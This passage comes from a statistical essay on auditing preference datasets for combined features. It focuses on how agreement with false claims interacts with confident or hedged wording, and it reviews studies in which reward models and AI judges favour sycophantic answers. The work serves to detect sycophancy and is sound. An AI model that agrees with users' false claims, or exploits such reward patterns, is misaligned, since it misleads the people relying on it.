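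These figures count only pairs that make the relevant comparison and assume that those pairs are divided equally between the groups. Existing data rarely meets both conditions. In the worked example, about 2.3% of random pairs compare agreement with correction when both responses are confident, and nine times as many do so when both are hesitant. Detecting a 10-point difference would then take about 9,300 random pairs, or 93,000 if the auditor cares only about false claims and one prompt in ten contains one. Using the indirect comparisons as well would reduce the 93,000 to just under 30,000, if the Bradley-Terry model holds.

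### Annotators and prompts

The sample sizes also assume that the labels are independent. But one annotator labels many pairs, and several pairs may share a prompt. Suppose 50 annotators label 20 pairs each, and any two choices by the same annotator have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the win rate is then 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times what it would be with independent labels, so the 1,000 pairs provide about as much information as 345 independent ones.

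The usual remedy is clustered standard errors, which allow labels from the same annotator to be correlated. Ham and colleagues re-examine regressions on conjoint data that use them because each person judged five or more pairs. The auditor can also use the bootstrap, repeatedly resampling annotators or prompts with all their labels and refitting the regression each time. If labels are substantially correlated within both annotators and prompts, the standard errors should allow for both.

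The coefficients for agreement, confidence and their combination should vary between annotators, because the differences that matter are in how much each annotator rewards these features. In a pairwise regression, a separate intercept for each annotator measures only whether that person favours whichever response appears first. An annotator's general generosity raises both responses equally, so it cancels out, as claim validity does.

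If every annotator judges both confident and hesitant responses, a general liking for agreement affects both win rates, so it partly cancels in the interaction. But if one group of annotators judged most of the confident pairs, the apparent interaction may just be a difference between the groups.

### Testing many combinations

Testing a long list of combinations requires a stricter standard for each test. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For the 253 feature pairs that 23 features can form, the level falls from 0.05 to about 0.0002. The true effect must then be about 4.56 standard errors from zero instead of 2.8, so detecting a 10-point interaction takes about 2,080 preference pairs instead of 784. With a shortlist of four combinations, detecting the same interaction takes about 1,110 preference pairs.

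The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × its rank/253. Every combination with that p-value or a smaller one goes on a list for follow-up. Under fairly general conditions, no more than 5% of the combinations on the list will be false alarms on average. This suits an exploratory search, since a later test on fresh data can remove the false alarms. Bonferroni is better for the final test, because a single false alarm there might lead a developer to relabel thousands of pairs.

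Corrections work only if the p-values are valid. Ham and colleagues show that a logistic regression with all two-way products can produce invalid p-values even with a moderate number of features. With 23 features, it has 276 coefficients. That might cause little trouble with 15,000 pairs but would be a serious concern with the 1,500 that contain a false claim. Fitting a smaller regression for each combination on the shortlist avoids the problem.

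### Searching with penalties and trees

A regression that tests hundreds of feature products usually needs a penalty on large coefficients. The lasso, for example, minimizes the prediction error plus a multiple of the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Many statisticians also want the model to be hierarchical, meaning that it includes a product only if it also includes the features that form it.

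Bien, Taylor and Tibshirani (2013), in *A lasso for hierarchical interactions*, limit the total size of the coefficients on the products that involve a feature to an amount tied to the feature's own coefficient. They cite the statistician David Cox's argument that large main effects are more likely to lead to appreciable interactions. They also argue that leaving out the main effects makes sense only if the zero point of each feature is special, which it usually isn't.

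Lim and Hastie (2013), in *Learning interactions through hierarchical group-lasso regularization*, group each product of two features with extra copies of its two main effects, so that the group enters the model as a whole or not at all. They show that their method finds interactions with accompanying main effects before pure interactions, where the main effects are zero.

This ordering is a drawback for preference data. Bien and colleagues centre the features before multiplying them, which reduces both main effects to zero in the worked example. The combination that single-feature audits miss is then a pure interaction, the kind that a hierarchical penalty makes hardest to find. It can still enter the model, but it needs stronger evidence. Lim and Hastie simulated data in which interactions occurred only between features without main effects. Their method did better than that of Bien and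 colleagues, which uses the main effects to limit how large the interactions can be.

Boosted trees did badly in the same simulations. This method adds up the predictions of thousands of small decision trees. Each tree splits the data on one feature and then on another, so it can represent an interaction. But the algorithm chooses the first split by how much that split alone improves the fit, which amounts to looking for a main effect. In the worked example, splitting on agreement alone gives a win rate of 49.9%, so the algorithm would probably start with another feature and might never reach the combination.

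An auditor with only a few dozen features doesn't need these shortcuts. A computer can easily test 253 products one at a time, or fit them all together while penalizing the products but not the main effects. Hierarchical methods are more useful for problems with thousands of variables. Lim and Hastie searched about 360 million possible pairs in simulated genetic data on 3,500 people. Their method selected markers closely associated with the true causes, but not the two interactions built into the data. When they tested those two interactions directly, the p-values were 0.48 and 0.66. The sample contained too little evidence for any search algorithm to find them reliably.

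### Testing whether a feature matters in any way

An auditor could test whether agreement affects choices at all, alone or together with other features, instead of testing every combination. This would take 23 tests instead of 253. Ham and colleagues developed a test of this kind for conjoint experiments, where researchers often take an average effect near zero as evidence that an attribute doesn't matter.

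Their method, the conditional randomization test, first calculates a statistic that grows when the attribute affects choices. They use the sum of the attribute's squared main effects and interactions, estimated with the method of Bien and colleagues. The test then redraws the attribute at random for every profile, according to the original experimental design, while keeping the choices and all other attributes fixed. It recalculates the statistic after each redraw, and their main analyses use 2,000 redraws. If the attribute has no effect of any kind, the real statistic should look like one of the recalculated ones. The p-value is essentially the share of recalculated statistics that are at least as large as the real one.

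They applied the test to an experiment in which 1,396 Americans chose between hypothetical immigrants. A test of the average difference between immigrants from Mexico and from Europe gave a p-value of 0.27, and the new test gave 0.042. The new test's p-value fell to 0.019 when the analysis included a measure of each respondent's ethnocentrism, even though fewer respondents had one. In another experiment, a test of the average effect of a congressional candidate's gender gave a p-value of about 0.9, and the new test gave about 0.03. The new test gave extra weight to the interaction between gender and party, after a separate set of choices between presidential candidates had suggested that interaction. A conventional test that also included the interaction gave a p-value of 0.40.

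These p-values are only suggestive, but the simulations give a clearer reason to use the method. With 3,000 choices, the method was about 20 percentage points more likely than a test of the average effect to detect an attribute whose interactions explained roughly 30% of the variance. When there were no interactions, it was only about 3 points less likely to detect an attribute's effect. A significant result doesn't show which combination is responsible, so the auditor still has to estimate the interactions.

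The test mainly requires researchers to know how the attributes were randomized, which is rarely possible with preference datasets. In HH-RLHF, whether a response agrees with the user depends on the prompt and on the model that wrote it, so agreement is not randomly assigned. An auditor could estimate the probability of agreement and use it to redraw which responses count as agreeing, but the p-values would be only as good as the estimate. The test works properly if the developer randomly chooses whether to instruct a model to agree or disagree with the user. It should then hold fixed only properties that the instruction cannot affect, such as the type of prompt.

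### When an additive model already predicts well

A regression with product terms can detect a rare combination of features that barely changes overall accuracy. Product terms can therefore be worth including even though the additive regression that Sharma and colleagues fitted to HH-RLHF was about as accurate as a large preference model.

Suppose labellers reward and penalize agreement and confidence as in the worked example when the claim is false, but ignore both features otherwise. If one prompt in ten contains a false claim, d_F would be more than five standard errors from zero in a regression on 15,000 pairs.

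A small gain in accuracy can also accompany a large change in the assistant. Shapira and colleagues show that as optimization becomes stronger, a few rare responses with very high rewards can come to dominate, and can even reverse the direction in which behaviour changes. Their idealized formula gives these results for the rewards in the worked example:

| Optimization strength β | Share of responses that agree | Share that agree confidently |
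|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 25% | 6% |
| 1 | 26% | 12% |
| 5 | 68% | 66% |

The average effect of agreement is zero, and weak optimization barely changes how often the assistant agrees. Under strong optimization, the assistant confidently agrees in about two thirds of its answers. This can happen only if the reward model has learned the interaction. A large reward model might learn it even when an additive regression predicts the labels almost as well.

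The objection is still reasonable when an auditor has tested for the interaction and found that it is small. If the confidence interval for d + d_F, the interaction on false claims, is narrow and close to zero, an additive model is probably good enough for this combination.

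## Matched pairs and controlled rewrites

A regression on existing data adjusts only for features the auditor has labelled, and it assumes a model of how those features combine. An auditor who can create new responses avoids most of these assumptions, because the interaction is then just the difference between two win rates.

### Four responses to one prompt

The auditor prepares four responses to each prompt, one for each combination of agreement and confidence, and keeps their length and politeness as similar as possible. If a user says that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, the responses might be:

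| | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Yes, the Great Wall is definitely visible from the Moon. | Yes, I think the Great Wall is probably visible from the Moon. |
| Correction | No, the Great Wall is definitely not visible from the Moon. | No, I think the Great Wall is probably not visible from the Moon. |

Labellers compare a response that agrees with the user with one that corrects them, once when both responses are confident and once when both are hedged. In the formula r = aA + cC + dAC, the reward difference is a + d for the confident pair and a for the hedged pair. The effect of confidence on its own, c, cancels because the two responses in each pair are equally confident.

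Suppose the auditor does this for 400 prompts that contain false claims:

| Comparison | Agreement wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both confident | 232 of 400 | 58% |
| Both hedged | 184 of 400 | 46% |
| Pooled | 416 of 800 | 52% |

The interaction is 58 − 46 = 12 percentage points. If the comparisons are independent, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{400} + \frac{0.46 \times 0.54}{400}} \approx 0.035$$

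This gives a 95% interval of about 5 to 19 points. The pooled win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so 52% is indistinguishable from 50%, and an audit of agreement alone would find no preference. But labellers chose agreement with a false claim over an equally confident correction 58% of the time, more than three standard errors above 50%. The hedged result is less clear, because 46% is only 1.6 standard errors below 50%.

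Two different people should judge the two comparisons for a prompt, since someone who saw both might notice what the auditor had changed. The auditor should also randomize who judges which comparison and the order of the responses on the screen. Repeating the experiment with correct claims would show whether confidence also makes labellers favour warranted agreement.

The same four responses can be used to check the Bradley-Terry model. Labellers can compare confident agreement with hedged agreement, and confident correction with hedged correction. Under the model, the log-odds of preferring the confident response are c + d in the first comparison and c in the second, so the difference gives another estimate of d. If the two estimates of d differ by more than chance would explain, the labellers' choices don't fit the model.

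### Using the pairing by prompt

Some false claims are more believable than others, so if agreement wins the confident comparison on a prompt, it is also more likely to win the hedged one. To take this into account, the auditor needs to know how often each pair of results occurred. Suppose the 400 prompts divide like this:

| | Agreement wins when hedged | Agreement loses when hedged |
|---|---|---|
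| Agreement wins when confident | 140 | 92 |
| Agreement loses when confident | 44 | 124 |

The auditor scores a prompt +1 if agreement wins only the confident comparison, −1 if it wins only the hedged one, and 0 otherwise. The average score is (92 − 44)/400, or 12 points as before, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(92 + 44)/400 - 0.12^2}{400}} \approx 0.029$$

The interval narrows to about 6 to 18 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general rule for comparing two language models on the same questions, and it applies equally well to two kinds of comparison on the same prompts:

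$$SE^2 = SE_1^2 + SE_2^2 - 2\rho\, SE_1 SE_2$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the two results for a prompt, about 0.34 in this example. A negative correlation would widen the interval.

Pairing makes the pooled win rate less precise, however, because two results from one prompt partly repeat each other. The standard error of the 52% rises from 1.8 to 2.0 points. Miller found a much larger increase on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, where allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error. Any bootstrap should therefore keep all paraphrases of a prompt together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for the same reason.

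Collecting more labels per comparison also helps, but the benefit is limited. Suppose the chance that a labeller chooses agreement is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across prompts. By Miller's arithmetic, a second label for each comparison cuts the variance of the win rate by a third, and no number of extra labels can cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of prompts halves the variance. New prompts are therefore the better use of a labelling budget, unless preparing four good responses costs much more than another label.

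### Finding matched pairs in existing data

The auditor can instead search an existing dataset for suitable pairs, which requires no new responses or preference labels. In each pair, one response should agree with the user and the other should correct the user. Both should be confident or both hedged, and they should be similar in length and politeness. The results then reflect the choices of the original labellers.

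However, matching leaves few usable pairs. In the three datasets graded by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the two responses were equally agreeable in between 40% and 70% of pairs, so those pairs can't be used to compare agreement with correction. Further requirements quickly reduce the number left. The table starts from the earlier example of 15,000 random pairs and assumes that length and politeness are independent of the other features and of each other.

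| Requirement, added to those above it | Both confident | Both hedged |
|---|---|---|
| One response agrees and the other corrects | 352 | 3,164 |
| Both in the same fifth of responses by length | 70 | 633 |
| Both in the same third by politeness | 23 | 211 |
| The user's claim is false | 2 | 21 |

This is a general problem with exact matching. *FLAME* (2017), a paper on matching large datasets, points out that matches do not exist when there are many properties to match on. *Matching with Text Data* (2018) puts the practical limit for documents at a few properties.

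Wider categories keep more pairs but make the matches worse. If the auditor treats all responses of 100 to 200 words as equally long, they can pair a 105-word agreement with a 195-word correction. *Examining the Efficacy of Coarsened Exact Matching* (2026) warns that matching on categories does not guarantee balance within them. The auditor should therefore keep the original word counts and use a regression to adjust for the remaining differences.

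The confident and hedged pairs must also come from comparable prompts. The four-response design meets this requirement because every prompt supplies both comparisons. In existing data, the two sets usually come from different prompts. The auditor should therefore compare them within each stratum or weight them to the same mix of prompts, to avoid a reversal like the earlier one.

Even a well-matched pair may differ in ways that nobody labelled. The two answers in Chatbot Arena usually come from different models, so the one that corrects the user might also be better informed. Rewriting a single answer gives the auditor more control over these differences.

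### Writing the responses with a language model

Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) created responses of this kind for *EVALUESTEER*, which tests whether reward models can adapt to a user's values and preferred style. For each of 24 prompts, GPT-4o wrote two answers with opposing stances on a survey question, such as whether to favour immigration. A language model then rewrote each answer in contrasting styles, including high and low confidence. Crossing the two stances with two levels of one style gives four responses and six possible pairs per prompt.

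To check the rewrites, Ghate and colleagues measured how often each version used assertive words and hedges:

| Marker rate | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive words | 0.024 | 0.0005 |
| Hedges | 0.003 | 0.069 |

If these are rates per word, a 200-word confident answer contains about five assertive words and at most one hedge, while a hedged answer of the same length contains about 14 hedges and almost no assertive words. The rewriting clearly changed how confident the answers sound, perhaps by more than ordinary answers vary.

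Ghate and colleagues checked each style only on its own measures, such as word counts for verbosity and assertive words for confidence, so we can't tell from their figures whether the hedged answers were also longer or more polite. Both are plausible, because hedges add words and the instructions for low confidence called for humility.

Three annotators also reviewed 200 of the responses. They agreed 98.8% of the time on whether the style was acceptable, but only 84.4% of the time on whether the response expressed the intended stance. In a sycophancy audit, the stance is agreement or correction, and hedging can make it unclear. "You may have a point" might not count as agreement, so the auditor should check that hedged agreement still accepts the user's claim.

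*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes a practical way to run such checks. The editing model must change only the target feature, leaving even clumsy wording alone, and can report that an edit is impossible. A second model, Claude Sonnet, checks the rewrite. If it fails, Claude Opus tries once to repair it, and the researchers discard it if it fails again. In the four-response design, the auditor should discard all four responses if one fails, because otherwise the confident and hedged comparisons would no longer cover the same prompts.

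Rewrites often change too much. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), annotators judged that 90.2% of a model's edits had damaged a paper's reasoning as intended, but that only 79.4% were minimal. Checks therefore need to cover the features that were meant to stay the same. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a useful starting point, a judge prompt that labels sycophancy, unsupported confidence and unnecessary length separately. However, the prompt counts a feature only when that feature is unwarranted, so it would miss the confidence of a well-supported correction. A rewrite check should record confidence whether or not it is justified.

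Length needs particular care, because Lamparth and colleagues, like Keough, describe evidence that its association with sycophancy can run in either direction.

The auditor should compare these features across all four kinds of response. Suppose the checks give these averages, with politeness scored from 0 to 4:

| Response | Words | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Confident agreement | 118 | 3.1 |
| Confident correction | 121 | 1.9 |
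| Hedged agreement | 131 | 2.6 |
| Hedged correction | 133 | 2.4 |

The hedged responses are about 12 words longer than the confident ones, but this does little harm because labellers compare responses with the same level of confidence. Politeness is a more serious problem. Agreeing responses are 1.2 points more polite than correcting ones when both are confident, but only 0.2 points more polite when both are hedged. Checking only whether the confidence rewrite changed average politeness would miss this, because confident and hedged responses both average 2.5. If each point of politeness adds 0.4 to the log-odds of winning, the extra point in the confident pair would raise the agreeing response's win rate from 46% to 56% even if agreement and confidence didn't interact. That would explain 10 of the 12 percentage points in the worked case.

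A placebo rewrite can reveal effects of rewriting that the checks miss. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions and found that a model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing a sentence without changing its meaning had almost the same effect, at 14.1%. They edited prompts, but an auditor can do the same with responses by paraphrasing the hedged ones without making them more confident, changing about as many words as the confidence rewrite did. Agreeing responses should still win about 46% of these comparisons. If they win 55%, much of the apparent interaction comes from the rewriting itself.

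Templates don't require a rewriting model. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), the user suggests an answer to a question, and the two responses are identical except for which answer they give. An auditor could add "definitely" or "I think" to both. Templates give precise control over wording, but labellers might react differently to one-line answers than to ordinary responses.

### Rewriting twice

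Comparing an original response with its rewrite measures the intended change together with everything else the rewriting model changed. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by rewriting twice. To measure how confidence affects a reward model's scores, for example, researchers would rewrite a confident response to be hedged, then rewrite the hedged version to be confident again. They would compare the two rewrites and leave out the original.

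Reber and colleagues' simplest test used film reviews and a feature that should not matter, whether a review begins with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did. One of these scored −7.6 on a reward model. GPT-4o fixed the typos while rewriting the review to begin with a consonant, and the score rose to −5.6. A single-rewrite comparison would therefore suggest that the initial vowel lowered the score by 2 points. Rewriting the new version to begin with a vowel again left the score at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect. Across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became more biased as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

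For existing reward models, too, comparing average rewards for responses with and without a feature gave much larger estimated effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than rewriting twice did. Both rounds of rewriting cost only about $60 for 25,000 film reviews.

In the four-response design, the auditor can apply the method separately to an agreeing response and a correcting one, so that all four final responses are rewrites. This should remove the effect of habits the model shows in both directions, such as fixing typos.

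Reber and colleagues prove that the method works under two assumptions, one of which is that the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. The politeness problem above violates this assumption if the model makes corrections blunter when it adds confidence and gentler when it adds hedges. The second rewrite would then bring the bluntness back instead of cancelling it.

The other assumption is that unintended changes have the same effect on the reward whatever the other features are. This is a problem when searching for interactions. If labellers like confident agreement mainly when the prose is tidy, an experiment with four tidy responses will overstate how much they reward it in ordinary data. The check on all four kinds of response is therefore still needed after rewriting twice.

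### Labels from people, reward models and AI judges

The same four responses can go to human labellers, a reward model or an AI judge, but the results answer different questions:

| Source of labels | What an interaction would show |
|---|---|
| People | Similar people with the same instructions prefer the combination |
| A reward model | Training an assistant against this model would reward the combination |
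| An AI judge | Preference data labelled by this judge would reward the combination |

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared human and AI preferences on the same pairs of answers. The researchers wrote 100 queries that expressed an opinion, such as the view that modern art is lazy, and used the double-rewrite method to produce a more and a less sycophantic answer to each. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted. People preferred the more sycophantic answer about 50% of the time, while three AI judges preferred it about 75% to 85% of the time. An auditor who replaced human labellers with one of these AI judges would have found a strong preference for sycophancy that the people did not share.

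Four reward models chose the sycophantic answer about as often as people did, but they disagreed with the human majority on roughly 40% of the pairs. Choosing answers by coin flip would also match people's overall rate, while disagreeing with the majority on half the pairs. A similar average is weak evidence that a reward model has learned what people prefer, so the auditor should also compare individual choices.

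Rewrites can also change several features at once. In an illustration from Bharadwaj and colleagues, a plain statement about exercise becomes an answer that calls the user "absolutely right" and the question "insightful". This changes agreement, flattery, enthusiasm and probably confidence. The rewrite may be a good example of sycophancy, but a preference for it wouldn't show which feature or combination labellers liked.

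A reward model has the practical advantage of scoring each response, so the auditor can calculate the interaction separately for every prompt:

$$d = (r_{\text{confident agreement}} - r_{\text{confident correction}}) - (r_{\text{hedged agreement}} - r_{\text{hedged correction}})$$

Anything that adds the same amount to all four scores cancels. The auditor averages d over prompts and estimates the standard error from its variation between prompts. Shapira and colleagues instead sampled 64 agreeing and 64 corrective responses for each prompt. Large samples average out the quirks of individual answers but not systematic differences, such as agreeing responses being shorter.

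An AI judge is a better choice when the developer plans to use that judge to label preference data. Its choices can vary between runs, but they are easy to repeat. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), combining paired comparisons with averages over repeated answers lets a controlled experiment detect differences several times smaller than it otherwise could. These methods make the judge's preference easier to measure, but they don't make it a better guide to what people prefer.

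New labels from any source may differ from those in the original dataset. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that a measured preference depends on who judges, which examples they see and what instructions they get. An auditor trying to explain an existing dataset should recruit people similar to the original annotators and reuse the original instructions.

### Choosing between matched pairs and regression

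Regression is better for screening many combinations in existing data, or for estimating how much a combination affects that dataset. Controlled pairs are better when the auditor has one or two combinations in mind, when the data contains too few of the right comparisons, or when a wrong conclusion would have serious consequences. The two methods work well in sequence, with regression used to produce a shortlist and controlled rewrites used to test each entry.

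The auditor should put both results on the same scale before deciding that the methods disagree. Win rates of 58% and 46% are log-odds of 0.32 and −0.16, so the interaction is 0.48, with a standard error of about 0.14 if the comparisons are independent. Suppose a regression on existing pairs with false claims gives an interaction of 0.15 with a standard error of 0.10. Only the first result is statistically significant, but the two estimates differ by 0.33 with a standard error of about 0.17. A difference of slightly less than two standard errors is only weak evidence that the methods disagree.

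A larger disagreement can have several causes:

| Regression on existing data | Controlled pairs | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | No interaction | An unlabelled feature, such as knowledge, accompanies the combination in the original responses; the judge mislabelled some responses; the rewrites barely changed confidence |
| No interaction | Interaction | The dataset has too few relevant comparisons; labelling errors hide the effect; the rewrites changed another feature |
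| Weak interaction | Strong interaction in the same direction | The rewrites vary confidence more than ordinary responses do |
| Interaction | Interaction in the opposite direction | The prompts or labellers differ; one of the methods has a serious measurement problem |

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the two kinds of data by correlating human choices with five features in their rewritten pairs and in 2,500 pairs of training data. The correlations were similar for length, vagueness and sycophancy. In the rewritten pairs, the correlation was substantially higher for structure, such as lists, and lower for jargon. They suggest that people may notice a feature more when it is the main difference between two responses. If so, a controlled experiment can correctly measure a preference that has less influence on ordinary choices.

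If matched pairs and controlled rewrites give different results, the auditor can check whether the labellers or the responses are the cause by asking the new labellers to judge a few hundred of the original pairs. If their choices largely match the original labels, the responses are the more likely cause, and the auditor should look for unlabelled features in the originals and unintended changes in the rewrites. If the new labellers choose differently, each result may be accurate for the labellers who produced it.

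## What studies of combined features have found

To show that agreement and another feature jointly affect preference, researchers need to vary the two independently and record which responses people or models choose. No published study appears to have done this for agreement and confidence in a public preference dataset. Several studies have done part of this, usually pairing agreement with explanation, praise or length.

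### Agreement and explanation

Alongside their 2023 audit of HH-RLHF, Sharma and colleagues ran an experiment on 266 misconceptions. About half came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer wrongly, and from a podcast that debunks health fads. GPT-4 suggested the rest. The researchers sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, the hardest being those that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. There were three kinds of response:

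- a bare correction, written by a person
- a correction with an explanation, written by a model
- a persuasive agreement, which a preference model had picked from 4,096 attempts

The Claude 2 preference model scored responses that persuasively agreed with a misconception above corrections without an explanation for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored corrections with an explanation above the persuasive agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreement higher 45% of the time.

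This suggests an interaction between agreement and explanation. A good argument might do more for a false claim, which would otherwise look wrong, than for a correction. But the experiment had no bare agreement, so it can't show whether this happened. Let A be 1 for agreement and E be 1 for a response that argues its case, and suppose the reward is

$$r = aA + eE + dAE$$

The comparison with the bare correction measures a + e + d, and the comparison with the explained correction measures a + d. Subtracting one from the other gives e, but nothing separates a from d. As a rough illustration, we can treat the 95% and the 45% as win rates on the same misconceptions. Then e is about 3.1 and a + d is about −0.2, and any of these results for the missing comparison would fit:

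| Bare agreement against bare correction | a | d | What explanation does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins 20% | −1.4 | +1.2 | Helps false agreement more than correction |
| Wins 45% | −0.2 | 0 | Helps both equally |
| Wins 70% | +0.8 | −1.0 | Helps correction more than false agreement |

In the middle row, the preference model only favors explanations, which is enough to explain the contrast between 95% and 45%. There are other possible causes. The 95% figure covers all the misconceptions, while the 45% figure covers only the hardest. The persuasive agreements also probably differed in length from the bare corrections, and a preference model had already selected the agreements for their appeal.

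The results by difficulty are better evidence of an interaction, because they compare the same two kinds of response at every level. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair, in which one response persuasively agreed with a misconception and the other corrected it and explained why. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The penalty for agreeing with a false claim therefore seems to shrink as the claim becomes more plausible. This is an interaction between agreement and a property of the prompt, though the agreeing responses may also have been better argued when the claim was more plausible.

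Sharma and colleagues also used the Claude 2 preference model to choose the best of 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, the chosen answer was sycophantic about 75% of the time. A perfect judge of truthfulness would have chosen a sycophantic answer only about 25% of the time, in cases where no truthful answer was available. Strong selection with this preference model therefore left many false agreements in place, whatever combination of features made them score well.

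### Confidence and unnoticed errors

Confident wording might make people less likely to notice that a claim is false. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this by giving five language models hidden instructions to answer assertively or cautiously. Other instructions asked for simple or complex language. The models wrote 1,500 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality, a second flagged errors, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. The researchers themselves checked 300 of the responses for each type of error.

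These are the shares of responses in which each group found a factual error:

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive responses, but crowdworkers flagged the fewest there, even though they had been told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The rates at which the two groups flagged errors differed by about 22 percentage points for assertive responses and 5 for cautious ones.

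Hosking and colleagues compared these gaps without fitting an interaction term. If they divided their 300 responses evenly among the five kinds of instruction (counting none as one), each error rate based on their own labels comes from about 60 responses, and the 17-point difference between the gaps is a little over two standard errors from zero. They also acknowledge that their labels were not strictly unbiased. The result is therefore only suggestive, but it has some support from another finding: crowdworkers flagged fewer errors in responses that sounded more assertive, whichever instruction the model had received.

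More assertive responses also tended to get higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. In a separate set of 900 responses, factual errors lowered the quality rating much less than refusals did. These findings make it plausible that labellers would reward a confident falsehood. However, the paper doesn't report whether factual errors lowered the rating less in assertive responses than in cautious ones, which would test the interaction.

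The study also didn't vary agreement, and its tasks gave the models few occasions to agree or disagree with a user. The results therefore can't show whether confidence helps a correction as much as it helps a false agreement.

### Agreement and praise

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied agreement and tone independently. They randomly assigned 224 Americans to discuss driverless cars with one of four chatbots built on GPT-4o. Two of the chatbots adopted the participant's opinion and argued for it, while the other two kept presenting both sides. One chatbot of each kind praised the participant, and the other kept a neutral, professional tone. Participants then rated the chatbot on several 7-point scales, including how authentic it seemed:

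| Tone | Presents both sides | Agrees with the user | Effect of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 4.03 | 3.55 | −0.48 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 | +0.38 |

Averaged over the two tones, agreement changed perceived authenticity by only −0.05 (p = 0.81), but the interaction between agreement and tone was statistically significant (p = 0.033). An audit that tests one feature at a time misses this kind of cancellation, though these results come from ratings of a chatbot, not from preference data.

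The evidence for the interaction is modest. Judging by the reported standard errors, the effects of −0.48 and +0.38 are each less than two standard errors from zero, so the data are better evidence of a difference between the two effects than of either effect alone. Sun and Wang planned for a medium-sized interaction, which would need at least 128 participants. The interaction they found was smaller, and a study would need about 380 participants for an 80% chance of detecting it.

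The tone manipulation also isolated praise less well than the design suggests. Participants rated the praising chatbots only slightly more complimentary than the neutral ones (4.97 against 4.81). The paper reports this difference as significant, but it is only about one standard error, based on the standard errors printed beside the averages. The neutral chatbots were also more formal, so both formality and the absence of praise may have contributed to the interaction.

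Sun and Wang suggest that people accept agreement or praise alone as sincere, but become suspicious when they get both. Lower authenticity was associated with lower trust. However, agreement made participants less annoyed and less critical, and praise made the chatbot seem more like a social presence. These effects were associated with higher trust. The paper reports the combined effect of agreement and praise on trust only through authenticity, so it doesn't show whether adding praise to agreement raises or lowers trust overall.

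*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a study of interpersonal advice, found an interaction in the same direction. People who considered hypothetical conflicts trusted a sycophantic model more, but the increase was smaller when the model had a human-like style. The interaction was −0.63 for moral trust (95% interval −1.16 to −0.10) and −0.57 for the likelihood of using the model again, though the second interval just reached zero.

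The effects of tone and agreement are harder to separate in other research. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compares four versions of an assistant, described as objective, baseline, soft-sycophantic and hard-sycophantic. If tone and agreement both change between versions, either could explain a difference in approval.

The two interactions suggest that an auditor shouldn't assume obvious flattery is the most effective form of sycophancy. People may find it harder to recognize agreement in a neutral tone as sycophancy, and so may be more likely to reward it. But participants in both studies rated one assistant at a time, and someone who finds a flattering answer insincere might still choose it over an answer that contradicts them.

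### Weak features in a reward model

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, claim that features with weak effects on their own influence preferences through their interactions. They trained ten language models to predict choices in HH-RLHF from the text alone. They then added four measurements of the response to each model's input: its length, its toxicity, whether it refused the request, and its similarity to the prompt. The best model's AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.84, and its accuracy from 72% to 83%.

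But the chosen and rejected responses barely differed on most of these measurements. Chosen responses were only about 16 characters longer on average, and refusal rates were almost identical. Oprea and Bâra conclude that the models learned how the features work together.

The gain shows that the measurements helped these models predict choices, but not why. Two features can look weak separately and strong together without interacting. Suppose labellers like detail and dislike repetition, so that one standard deviation more detail raises the reward by 0.5 and one standard deviation more repetition lowers it by 0.5. If the correlation between detail and repetition is 0.9, detail measured alone will appear to add only about 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.05. A regression that includes both features would recover their full effects without a product term.

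When Oprea and Bâra added the measurements one at a time, the results didn't point to a strong joint effect either:

| Added to the text | AUC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.74 | |
| Length | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| Toxicity | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Refusal | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| Similarity to the prompt | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| All four | 0.84 | 0.10 |

The four separate gains add up to 0.16, but the gain from all four measurements together is only 0.10, so the measurements seem to provide some of the same information. This overlap could hide interactions, but the larger gain from using all four measurements rather than one is not evidence for them.

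A test of interactions would compare two models that both have the measurements, only one of which can combine them. The formula for the reward in the paper is

$$r = w^\top h + \phi^\top f + \psi^\top (h \odot f)$$

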